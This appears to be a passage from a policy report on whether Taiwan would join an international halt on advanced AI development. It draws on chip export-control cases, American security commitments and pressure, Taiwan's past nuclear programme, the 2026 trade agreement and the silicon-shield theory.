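The largest known failure involved AI accelerators. In October 2024 TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

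Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies through shell companies. He attributed the number to government officials. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so two million would make a million accelerators, with a combined rated speed equal to roughly 800,000 H100s. If Huawei lost a quarter of the accelerators in packaging, the rest could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 40% of rated speed. That is some 2,000 times the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a leak of this size would defeat a halt.

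TSMC says its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips. This is partly fair, since Sophgo was not on any American list at the time. But TSMC had made the 910B's predecessor until 2020, and an order for so many large AI dies from a little-known designer should have raised questions.

In November 2024, according to Reuters, Washington ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips at 7nm and below for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau presented this rule as a response to public requests for clearer procedures, but the Sophgo discovery three months earlier must have shaped it. The rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced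 logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company gave grounds to think otherwise.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, since American law allows a fine of twice the value of the transactions. Neither the Bureau nor TSMC appears to have announced a penalty since. A fine of $1 billion would be less than 2% of TSMC's operating profit for 2025. Washington could also cut off the American equipment and software TSMC depends on, which is a stronger threat than a fine and probably the main reason TSMC has cooperated.

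### South Africa, 2025

Taipei has announced one chip restriction against a foreign country entirely on its own initiative. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and was pressing it to leave the capital, Pretoria. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's trade agency announced that 47 products, including processors and memory chips, would need prior approval for export to South Africa. It said South Africa's actions had harmed Taiwan's national and public security. The measure was due to take effect after 60 days' notice.

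Taiwan suspended the measure two days later. Its foreign ministry said South Africa had asked for talks about the office. The notice period had barely begun, so the measure probably didn't stop any shipments.

South Africa buys a negligible share of Taiwan's chips, so the restriction would have cost Taiwanese companies almost nothing. South Africa could have retaliated, though, because it is the largest producer of platinum and a major producer of palladium, both of which the electronics industry uses. Taipei may have wanted talks from the start, in which case the threat worked. The announcement and quick suspension are therefore not good evidence that Taiwan would accept losses or that it backs down easily.

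The episode is relevant to a halt because Taipei singled out a whole country over its government's conduct, and making supply conditional on a halt would require the same. Officials needed only a ministry notice, and their reason had nothing to do with weapons. However, they were defending Taiwan's standing abroad, which its government cares about more than almost anything except defence. Taipei has never restricted exports to a country over that country's AI policy.

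### The arrests of May 2026

Smugglers can also divert accelerators after a legitimate sale, once the chips are inside finished servers. Taiwan made its first arrests for this in May 2026. Prosecutors said three suspects had sent at least one shipment of Super Micro servers to China through Japan and Hong Kong, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. After detaining them, the authorities seized about 50 more servers that the group had planned to export with forged documents.

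If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the seizure kept about 400 chips out of China. That is useful but tiny compared with the Sophgo leak. The Insider reported that American officials believe Nvidia equipment worth billions of dollars has reached China in recent years.

The prosecutors used a Taiwanese forgery law to enforce an American policy, because Taiwan had no suitable export offence. The arrests show that Taiwan will act against its own residents when Washington cares about the goods. The arrests cost the chip industry nothing, since the manufacturer had already been paid for the servers and the public case involved none of the large assemblers.

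### The American rule of November 2026

The most recent case began with a gap in the January 2025 rule. In an April notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists the three ways a foundry could overcome the presumption that a chip was controlled: the designer was on an approved list, the packaging company was on an approved list, or the designer met the criteria for an "authorized" designer. The second way let Chinese designers order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung without a US licence by going through an independent packaging company, which would confirm that the design fell outside the controls.

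The Bureau's rule of 19 November closed this route. Its preamble, as The Vanguard USA summarises it, covers designers that are based in three groups of countries or have an ultimate parent company there. These designers can no longer rebut the presumption unless the Bureau has approved or authorised them. China is in the group of countries under American arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule applies according to where the designer or its parent is based.

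The rule also affects friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Taiwan and in two groups of mostly allied countries can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers cannot. Those that don't already have approved status face immediate disruption.

TSMC has confirmed very little about its response. In an email to Reuters on 20 November, it said that it was aware of the new regulations, would comply with them "as applicable", and doesn't comment on market rumours, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet People News carries the same reply in Chinese in *美禁令生效！傳停供中國16奈米晶片 台積電回應了*. TSMC did not say in either version that it had stopped a shipment.

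Two unnamed sources told Reuters that TSMC had halted affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below until the customers obtained American licences. They said TSMC's guidance generally limited these customers to 28nm and 40nm chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, and called for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes.

The *Financial Times* had reported the day before that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including phone chips. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) notes that this report did not describe a stop to all supplies or identify the processors affected. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, a *Nikkei Asia* source said that TSMC was also holding shipments to designers outside China while it checked them.

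A partial suspension is very likely, because three news organisations reported much the same thing within days. The number of customers affected is much less certain, and nobody has published the number of wafers or the expected length of the delay.

TSMC seems to have acted faster than in 2020, partly because the new rule gave it less time. Goods already in transit when the rule was published could still be delivered under the old rules within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 2020 rule had protected wafers still in the factory. Chinese designers therefore had much less chance to stockpile than Huawei did, though they could order until the last moment. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7nm process before 19 November, but Reuters could not verify how the designers'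 chips were made.

The rule will hurt Chinese customers more than TSMC. TSMC makes processors for phones sold by Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider told the *Financial Times* that Washington would very likely license such chips, but that waiting for approval would seriously delay production. All of TSMC's Chinese customers together bring in a little over $3 billion a quarter, so its loss must be smaller than that. The rule spares the customers who matter most to TSMC and to Taiwan, because the approved list includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple as well as the Taiwanese designers MediaTek and Realtek.

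Whether the cut-off lasts depends on the US government. The rule is interim, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the US government was divided.

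The same document rescinded an earlier American plan that looked more like halt-conditioned supply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes the rescission and says the Bureau had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the retreat partly to protests from industry and American allies. A halt that used chips to influence governments would have to survive similar protests.

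### Does the pattern hold?

The six cases suggest that TSMC complies quickly with American rules, while Taipei rarely starts a costly cut-off alone.

| Case | Who started it | How fast supply stopped | Who bore most of the cost | Did it leak? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Washington | New orders at once, shipments after 120 days | Huawei | Yes, through Sophgo | Yes |
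| Russia, 2022 | Washington and its allies; Taipei joined the next day | Apparently within days | Russian buyers | Yes, through traders in other countries | Yes, and Taipei widened it |
| Sophgo, 2024 | TSMC, after an outside discovery | Soon after the discovery, but after some two million dies had left | Sophgo and Huawei | The supply was itself a leak | Yes |
| South Africa, 2025 | Taipei | It never stopped | Almost nobody | No | Suspended after two days |
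| Server arrests, 2026 | Taiwanese prosecutors | After at least one consignment had left | The suspects | Yes, before the arrests | Too early to judge |
| American rule, November 2026 | Washington | Reportedly within days | Chinese chip designers | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

The first half of the pattern is well supported. Each time Washington changed its rules, TSMC promised to comply and seems to have stopped taking or shipping the affected orders within days. It did so even when the customer provided a seventh of its revenue. But the Sophgo case shows that a foundry willing to comply may not know who its customers are. TSMC obeyed the rule against supplying Huawei for four years and still made Huawei's dies for part of that time.

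Compliance has also cost TSMC little revenue, because demand has exceeded its capacity for most of this period and it could sell a banned customer's share of that capacity to others. In a slump, TSMC would have a stronger reason to seek exemptions or to ask fewer questions about a new customer.

The evidence about Taipei is weaker, because American rules usually stopped supply before Taiwan had to decide anything. Taiwan did not ban sales to Huawei in 2020, perhaps because it was unwilling, or perhaps only because a ban seemed pointless after the American one. Officials may also have refused export permits in cases that never became public.

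A better test came when Washington loosened its controls and licensed some sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and H200, whose dies TSMC makes. Taipei had reason to object, since China's armed forces might use the chips, and the ministry could have added them to its list of controlled goods without a vote. It does not appear to have tried. This suggests that Taiwan's government follows Washington when controls loosen as well as when they tighten, although one case, in which China was slow to buy the chips, isn't enough to prove it.

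Taiwan has long restricted business with China for its own reasons, but mostly in investment and technology. According to Asia Times, the government banned technology transfers to China until the early 1990s but enforced the ban weakly, so companies routed their investments through Hong Kong. It later replaced the ban with a screening system. In 2022 Foxconn invested in the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup without applying for approval. The government fined Foxconn, which gave up the investment. In late 2023 Taiwan named more than 20 core technologies that it wanted to keep from China, including those for making chips smaller than 14nm.

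Taipei adopted these measures without needing an American order, even though they can be costly for the companies concerned, which is evidence that it doesn't only do what Washington says. But the measures keep valuable knowledge at home and protect Taiwan's lead in chipmaking, whereas a halt would require Taiwan to give up sales to reduce a danger that every country shares.

Six cases are too few to support a firm prediction, and they aren't independent. The Sophgo affair, for example, was a breach of the Huawei ban and led to the rule that Washington tightened in November 2026. All but one targeted China or Russia, which Taiwan's government already regards as hostile. The exception, South Africa, had just tried to move Taiwan's office out of its capital. The delays to Israeli and other non-Chinese designers come closest to a refusal of friendly customers, but Washington imposed them and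 the designers can apply for approval.

The record is therefore most informative about a halt led by the United States and aimed at China. It is much less informative about a halt that Washington opposes, or one that requires Taiwan to turn away Japan or Germany. It offers almost no evidence about a production limit, because none of the six cut-offs required TSMC to make fewer chips. After the largest of them, the loss of Huawei as a customer, TSMC sold more than before.

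## The American security commitment and the record of American pressure

TSMC obeys American chip rules largely because its factories need American equipment. Taiwan's government has another reason to go along with Washington, which is that the United States supplies nearly all of Taiwan's imported weapons and is the only country strong enough to stop a Chinese invasion. This dependence would be Washington's best means of persuading Taipei to join a halt it wanted, and Taipei's main reason to stay out of one that Washington opposed.

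### What the United States has promised

The United States and the Republic of China agreed in a treaty of December 1954 that an armed attack on either in the western Pacific would endanger both. Each would then "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which left the choice of action open. When President Jimmy Carter recognised Beijing on 1 January 1979, he gave the one year's notice needed to end the treaty, which lapsed on 1 January 1980. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued to save the treaty, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case. Carter had shown that a president could end the commitment without asking Congress.

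Many in Congress thought Carter had left Taiwan with too little, and in April 1979 they passed the Taiwan Relations Act. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2016), makes it American policy to provide Taiwan with "arms of a defensive character" and to keep the United States able to resist force or coercion against the island, but it doesn't require the United States to use that ability. The Act promises Taiwan as many weapons as it needs for self-defence, but lets the president and Congress judge the need. If China threatens Taiwan, the president must inform Congress, and together they decide what to do.

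The Taiwan Relations Act covers economic pressure as well as war. It treats any attempt to determine Taiwan's future by "boycotts or embargoes" as a threat to peace, in a passage included in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, a collection of the main documents. If China answered a chip cut-off with an embargo, Taipei could cite this passage. Beijing could reply that it was only retaliating against a trade restriction, not trying to determine Taiwan's future. Even if Congress agreed with Taipei, the Act wouldn't oblige the United States to break the embargo.

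In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan sent Taiwan six further promises, known as the Six Assurances, because he was about to sign a communiqué with Beijing on reducing arms sales to the island. He said the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales, to consult Beijing about them or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. He also said it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate, and that its position on sovereignty over Taiwan had not changed. The assurances are statements of policy, so a later president can drop them without breaking any law.

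American governments have deliberately left open whether they would fight for Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. It is meant to deter China from attacking and to keep Taiwan from declaring independence in the belief that American forces would defend it. In March 1996, when China was firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, although no treaty required it. Joe Biden said several times as president that American forces would defend the island, and each time his officials said that policy had not changed. Donald Trump has declined to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan.

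Relying on the American commitment therefore requires Taiwan to predict what a particular president would do. A halt agreement would probably have to last for decades, and Taipei can't know who will be president for most of that time.

### Arms sales and the defence budget

The Trump administration approved a record $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, and a second package worth about $14 billion was still awaiting Trump's approval in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Taiwan presses case for U.S. arms* (2026). The second package includes Patriot interceptors and other air defence missiles. Trump told Fox News that month that he was holding it "in abeyance" and called it a "very good negotiating chip" with China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. He still hadn't approved it in late November. Zack Cooper of the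 American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expected no announcement for at least another month, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*.

Politics explains only part of the delay in delivering American weapons to Taiwan. Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, put Taiwan's backlog of American arms orders at almost $30 billion and note that some of the delays began before Trump took office. Taiwan received its first two F-16V fighters only in October 2026 and three more in November. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, told them that the United States can't make missiles fast enough while it is using the same types in its war with Iran. Taipei would therefore value earlier delivery more than a promise of more weapons in return for joining a halt.

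Washington also wants Taiwan to spend more of its own money on defence, and Taiwan has promised to raise that spending to 5% of GDP. The Cabinet has proposed NT$1.1225 trillion ($35.3 billion) for 2027, or 3.01% of GDP, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal, defense spending at 3.01% of GDP* (2026). Spending 5% of the same GDP would cost about $23 billion more a year.

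President Lai Ching-te asked for NT$1.25 trillion of special defence spending on top of the normal budget. In late April or early May the top American diplomat in Taipei urged legislators to pass a "comprehensive" version, including drones and integrated air defence, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan Parliament approves extra defence spending but less than what government seeks*. On 8 May the opposition parties, which control the legislature, cut the spending to NT$780 billion, 62% of the request, and limited it to American weapons. Of this, NT$300 billion is for the December 2025 package and NT$480 billion is for the one that Trump has yet to approve, according to Focus Taiwan's *DPP regrets defense budget cuts, warns of gap in Taiwan's defensive capabilities* (2026).

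The Cabinet tried again in September with a supplementary budget that included NT$145.7 billion of the rejected spending, for drones and air defence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). In October, more than 150 requests to release defence funds that legislators had approved but frozen were waiting for a committee that had not scheduled a meeting on them, according to UA.News' *More than 150 requests to unfreeze defense funds remain unreviewed in Taiwan*.

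American pressure works less reliably on the legislature than on the Cabinet or TSMC. Legislators agreed to pay for American weapons but refused to fund much of what Washington wanted Taiwan to build for itself. A halt law that closed part of the chip industry would be much harder to pass than an arms budget, even if the de facto American ambassador lobbied for it.

### Taiwan at the Trump-Xi meetings

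Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Trump said afterwards that they had discussed American arms sales to Taiwan "in great detail". Agreeing to consult Xi about the sales would break one of the Six Assurances. Trump may not have done that, but discussing them in detail comes close. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said policy was unchanged.

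Trump's remarks worried Taipei more than any change in official wording. He advised Taiwan to "cool it a little bit" and called it a very small island beside a very powerful country. *Trump says he will speak to Taiwan's Lai on arms deal* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that he also said the last thing the United States needed was a war 9,500 miles away. Lai replied that outside forces must not determine Taiwan's future.

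The September meeting left the arms package undecided. Analysts thought Washington might delay it because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). If American officials avoid upsetting Beijing before each summit, a long negotiation over a joint halt could delay arms sales for years, even if neither side mentioned Taiwan.

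Beijing has also been trying to get Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwan's independence, instead of its usual wording that it "does not support" it. In September Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised the Chinese account of a summit after Chinese officials had urged the stronger wording, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump used the usual wording.

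Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the White House had not issued its own account and that Taiwanese shares fell 4.4% that day. The fall is poor evidence that investors feared a deal over the island, because the new American rule on chip foundries took effect the same day.

### How Washington ended Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme

The closest precedent for a halt in Taiwan is the end of its attempt to build an atomic bomb. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Within about three years, a Taiwanese military research institute had drawn up a plan to buy a heavy-water reactor and a plant to extract plutonium from its used fuel. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised Chiang Kai-shek on science, objected, but the government went ahead less openly and gave much of the work to the nominally civilian Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. In 1969 Taiwan bought a 40-megawatt research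 reactor from Canada, which began operating in 1973. India used plutonium from a reactor of similar design in its 1974 nuclear test.

Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but lost its United Nations seat in October 1971 and its membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency soon after. In December 1971 the United States, Taiwan and the Agency signed an agreement that kept inspectors working on the island. Taiwan accepted because its planned American-designed power stations needed American fuel, which Washington would supply only under inspection.

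In 1973 American objections stopped a West German company from selling Taiwan a plant for extracting plutonium. By 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was preparing to extract it in its own laboratory. In September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not do this. In 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan shut down its Canadian reactor, dismantle the laboratory and hand over its plutonium, and made clear that nuclear cooperation was at stake. Taiwan gave in, and later restarted the reactor under closer monitoring. In 1978 Chiang, by then president, complained to the American ambassador that few other countries would tolerate such treatment.

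Taiwan quietly resumed nuclear weapons work in the 1980s. David Albright and Andrea Stricker, who published a history of the programme in 2018, conclude that its leaders wanted to be able to build bombs quickly if they ever decided to. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA. In January 1988 the CIA took him to the United States, and President Chiang Ching-kuo died a few days later. American officials presented their evidence to the new president, Lee Teng-hui, and demanded that he end the programme. Taiwan closed its research reactor for good that year and gave up its heavy water.

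The inspections have continued for more than half a century after Taiwan lost its seat. Taiwan shut down its last nuclear power station in May 2025, but inspectors still have to check its used fuel.

### How far a chip halt would resemble it

In the 1970s the United States controlled Taiwan's access to reactor fuel, and today it controls access to chipmaking equipment and software. Taiwan has had no easy substitute for either. American pressure worked while the defence treaty was in force, and it still worked after the treaty ended because Taiwan had no other protector.

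Limiting the production of AI accelerators would be much harder for Taiwan than closing the weapons programme was. The programme was secret, employed few people and earned nothing. Taiwanese voters couldn't object to its closure because they didn't know about it, and until July 1987 they lived under martial law. AI accelerators are one of TSMC's main businesses, and the company's investors, employees and suppliers would immediately notice any limit on production. A Taiwanese president could not settle such a limit with an American envoy in a few weeks, as Lee did with the closure of the weapons programme.

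A halt might more closely resemble the end of Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme if it only changed who could buy the chips. TSMC would then lose little revenue, and Taipei would give up its freedom to choose customers, much as it once gave up a military option. A production limit has no parallel in the nuclear case. The nearest equivalent would have been an American demand that Taiwan close its nuclear power stations, but Washington instead supplied their fuel.

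The nuclear case also shows that Taiwan may agree to American demands without complying. It gave its promise in 1976, accepted tougher terms in 1977 and was working on weapons again within a few years. Inspectors were in the country throughout, but a CIA informant provided much of the decisive evidence. Taiwan could not hide a factory for leading-edge chips as it hid laboratory work, because the factory would need a great deal of power and machines that only a few companies make. Slow enforcement, such as failing to check where Taiwanese companies sent servers from their plants abroad, would be easier to hide.

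Taiwan's leaders also had reasons to doubt the United States when they pursued the bomb. Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and Jimmy Carter ended the mutual defense treaty seven years later. Washington was asking Taiwan to give up a weapon while making American protection less certain. If Washington asked Taiwan to halt a nuclear weapons program today while withholding arms sales to please Beijing, it might again get a promise that Taiwan did not fully intend to keep.

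### The 2026 trade agreement

In 2026 Washington used tariffs rather than security to get what it wanted from Taiwan's chip industry. The two sides agreed on the outline on 15 January and signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February through the offices that serve as their embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. The agreement defines Taiwan's territory by the name Taiwan uses at the World Trade Organization.

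Under the agreement, the tariff on most Taiwanese goods fell from 20% to 15%. International Trade Insights (2026) explains that the new rate includes the normal duty, so a product with a normal duty of 4% would be taxed at 15% in total, down from 24%. On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorise it. The ruling did not affect the president's power to tax imports on national security grounds under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which is the basis for tariffs on chips.

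Taiwan's main concession was money for American factories. Taiwanese chip and technology companies committed to at least $250 billion of new direct investment in the United States, according to the Commerce Department fact sheet summarised in Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026). Taiwan's government would add at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. The guarantees equal more than a quarter of Taiwan's 2025 GDP, although Taiwan would pay only if borrowers defaulted. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the guarantees would mostly help smaller companies, according to Transport Topics' *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*.

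In return, Washington promised to cap both the general tariff and the Section 232 rate at 15%, according to MLex's *US, Taiwan sign semiconductor trade deal* (2026). Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States can also import some chips free of Section 232 duty, up to 2.5 times a factory's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times once it is finished. For a factory planned at 25,000 wafers a month, that means 62,500 wafers at first and 37,500 later.

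The protection for chips is less secure than the rest of the deal. International Trade Insights notes that the agreement does not mention Section 232. The promise of preferential treatment appears instead in the *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which the Office of the US Trade Representative issued on the day of the signing. Taiwan says its chips will get the most favourable treatment available, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026). A future administration could withdraw that treatment without formally breaking the agreement, so it could use the threat of withdrawal to press Taiwan over a halt.

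The export control commitments matter most for a halt, and they led to Taiwan's October plan for AI chips. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that some of Taiwan's controls would in future "correspond to American ones", according to The Straits Times. Washington had wanted tighter controls for years and got a written commitment once it tied the controls to tariffs, but Taiwan has been slow to carry out that commitment.

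Parts of the agreement would conflict with a halt. The investment is partly for AI production in the United States, and Kung has described plans to raise billions of dollars for industrial parks there that would supply Nvidia and other makers of AI hardware. If Washington later asked for a production limit, it would be asking Taiwanese companies to idle factories it had pressed them to build.

### American demands to move chip production

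In September 2025 Lutnick went beyond seeking investment and proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need. He argued that the United States could hardly defend Taiwan if it first had to get its chips from there. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her negotiators had never agreed to a 50-50 split and would not. In January 2026 Lutnick spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States and threatened a tariff of about 100% on companies that did not build there. Cheng called the 40% target impossible.

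Taiwan thus gave way on money, which its companies could spread over many years, but refused to accept a fixed share of production. TSMC raised its Arizona pledges during the same period, partly for commercial reasons. Lutnick's threat increased the pressure, but it is not evidence that Taipei would agree to make fewer chips, because every version of his demand let TSMC keep expanding.

The need for legislative approval could also delay or weaken a similar agreement on AI. The trade deal takes effect only after Taiwan's legislature approves it, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Washington would have to persuade the same opposition parties that cut the defence budget.

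### What Taiwanese people expect from the United States

Taiwanese are divided over whether the United States would send troops if China invaded, but more of them expect indirect help. Wu and Lai report that about half the public expected American troops in polls over the past five years by the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a think tank funded by Taiwan's government. In its September 2024 poll of about 1,200 people, 52% expected the United States to send forces, while 74% expected indirect help such as weapons, food and medical supplies.

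Another series shows how quickly expectations can change. The Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation, a private pollster, found in October 2021 that 65% of adults believed American troops would come. The share fell to 34.5% in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States declined to send troops there. Each poll questioned just over 1,000 people, so sampling error can't explain a fall of 30 percentage points.

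Even fewer people trust the United States in general. In a September 2023 survey of about 1,200 people by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, 34% considered the United States trustworthy, down from 45% two years earlier. People can distrust a country and still expect it to defend them out of self-interest, which probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 52%. All these surveys predate Trump's description of the arms package as a negotiating chip. Wu and Lai find that attitudes have stayed about the same, which suggests that his remarks have not caused another fall like the one in 2022.

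Pollsters don't seem to have asked about TSMC's move abroad as regularly, so it is hard to say how opinion has changed as the Arizona plans have grown. Politicians' behaviour is indirect evidence that voters care where TSMC makes its best chips. The government insists that the newest processes will stay in Taiwan, and the Kuomintang wants the legislature to approve any transfer of them.

### What Taipei would do in four cases

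Taipei's response to a halt would depend mainly on whether Washington wanted one and whether Taiwan's leaders trusted the American security commitment. The table assumes that China still claims Taiwan and has not attacked it.

| | Taipei trusts the commitment | Taipei does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington wants the halt | Joins, and bargains over money and its place in the agreement | Joins on paper, asks for payment in advance and enforces slowly |
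| Washington does not want the halt | Stays out | Almost certainly stays out, and may look for other protectors |

If Washington wanted the halt and Taipei trusted it, Taiwan would very probably refuse to supply chips to non-members. American law would already bind TSMC, and Taiwan's government would gain little by resisting. In return for cooperating, it would ask for faster arms deliveries, a guaranteed tariff rate on its other chips and a say in how inspectors handled TSMC's secrets. A production limit would take much longer to negotiate, and I expect the legislature would demand compensation before voting.

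If Washington wanted the halt but Taipei distrusted Washington, TSMC would still obey American rules, but the Taiwanese government would have more reason to hold back. It might delay its own legislation, ask for weapons before it acted and do little to police servers that Taiwanese companies assemble abroad. A joint halt with China would deepen the distrust, because Taiwanese leaders would suspect that Trump or a successor had traded a concession on Taiwan for Xi's agreement. They might also seek their own assurances from Beijing. The Kuomintang's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi in April 2026 and favours pursuing peace with China alongside a strong defence.

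If Washington opposed the halt and Taipei trusted American protection, Taiwan would stay out of the halt rather than embargo its protector and TSMC's main customers. At most, Taipei might take steps that did Washington no harm, such as keeping a register of the chips in its own data centres.

Taiwan would have the most political freedom to join the halt if Washington opposed it and Taipei no longer relied on Washington. Even then, joining would make little sense, because the United States could still cut off chipmaking equipment, and a coalition of, say, European states and Japan would find it very hard to replace American forces. Taiwan might join if it had already lost American protection and Beijing wanted the halt, but China would then have so much influence over the island that Taipei would hardly be making the decision itself.

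Whether Taiwan would join a halt therefore depends largely on Washington's position, while trust affects how much Taiwan would ask for and how well it would enforce the halt. This assumes that American governments can use Taiwan's dependence on the United States against it, which some people doubt.

### Whether Washington could carry out a threat

The United States depends on Taiwan's factories too. If Washington threatened to abandon Taiwan unless it joined a halt, Taiwanese leaders could reasonably doubt the threat, because carrying it out might put those factories under Chinese control. They could therefore refuse to join and still expect American protection.

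This argument works well against a threat of complete abandonment, but Washington has rarely needed to make that threat. In the 1970s it threatened to end nuclear cooperation, and in 2026 it threatened tariffs. Trump has held back an arms package while his officials say policy is unchanged. The United States can take such steps one at a time and reverse them if they do too much harm. A 100% tariff on chips would also hurt American buyers, but exemptions for companies that build in the United States would reduce the damage.

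The United States also might not defend Taiwan, even though it depends on Taiwan's chips. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that losing those chips would harm the United States far less than a war with China. It recommends easing tensions with Beijing to gain time while chip production moves to the United States and its allies. At the time, no factory in the United States was making chips at 7nm or below. TSMC now makes 4nm chips in Arizona, so the recommended policy is partly under way.

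An agreement to halt the building of larger AI systems would weaken Taiwan's position. The United States would need fewer new accelerators, so Taiwan would have less to withhold in a later dispute, although American companies would still need its chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers. Taiwan would therefore have its greatest bargaining power before it signed, and would be wise to ask then for arms deliveries and guaranteed access to equipment.

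## Theories of how chip dependence affects China's choice to use force

Under a coalition-first halt, Taiwan would be asked to stop selling AI chips to China, which claims the island. Analysts disagree about whether this would make a Chinese attack more likely. Some think chips protect Taiwan because a war would destroy a supply that almost everyone needs. Others think chips endanger it because a war would hurt the United States more than China. Most of these analysts were considering an AI race or ordinary trade, and a halt would change some of their premises.

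### The silicon shield

Addison, a Hong Kong journalist who had edited an electronics trade magazine, popularized the phrase "silicon shield". In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), he noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest maker of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. He argued that a Chinese attack would cut off much of the world's supply, hurt companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco, and wipe trillions of dollars off share prices in America, Japan and Europe. He concluded that China would hesitate to attack and that the United States would very probably fight if it did. Eight months later, in the Taipei Times (2001), he went further and wrote that China's "hands are tied" and that American intervention was "certain".

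Addison's claim about deterring China depends heavily on his claim about the United States. Nearly all the losses he lists fall on American, Japanese and European companies, so they would restrain Beijing only if those companies' governments retaliated. His evidence about China is that its president at the time, Jiang Zemin, had been minister of electronics and had a son in the chip business. That suggests Jiang would have understood the damage to the world's computer industry, but not that China would have suffered much of it.

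China has since become a huge buyer of chips, which gives it a more direct reason for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* reports that China imports over $400 billion of chips a year and makes about 16% of the chips it uses. The article argues that this reliance makes using force more harmful to China but is unlikely to prevent a war, because China would accept almost any loss to keep unification possible and would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. Such a declaration is the hardest case for any deterrent, so losses too small to stop China then might still matter when its leaders could wait without losing anything.

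Addison compares Taiwan with Kuwait, whose oil he thinks was the real reason an American-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army in 1991. The comparison supports his claim about American intervention but counts against his claim about deterrence, because Kuwait's oil did not stop Saddam Hussein from invading. In the Taipei Times he says Saddam miscalculated by expecting Western countries to stay out. A Chinese leader could make the same mistake, and strategic ambiguity makes it easier.

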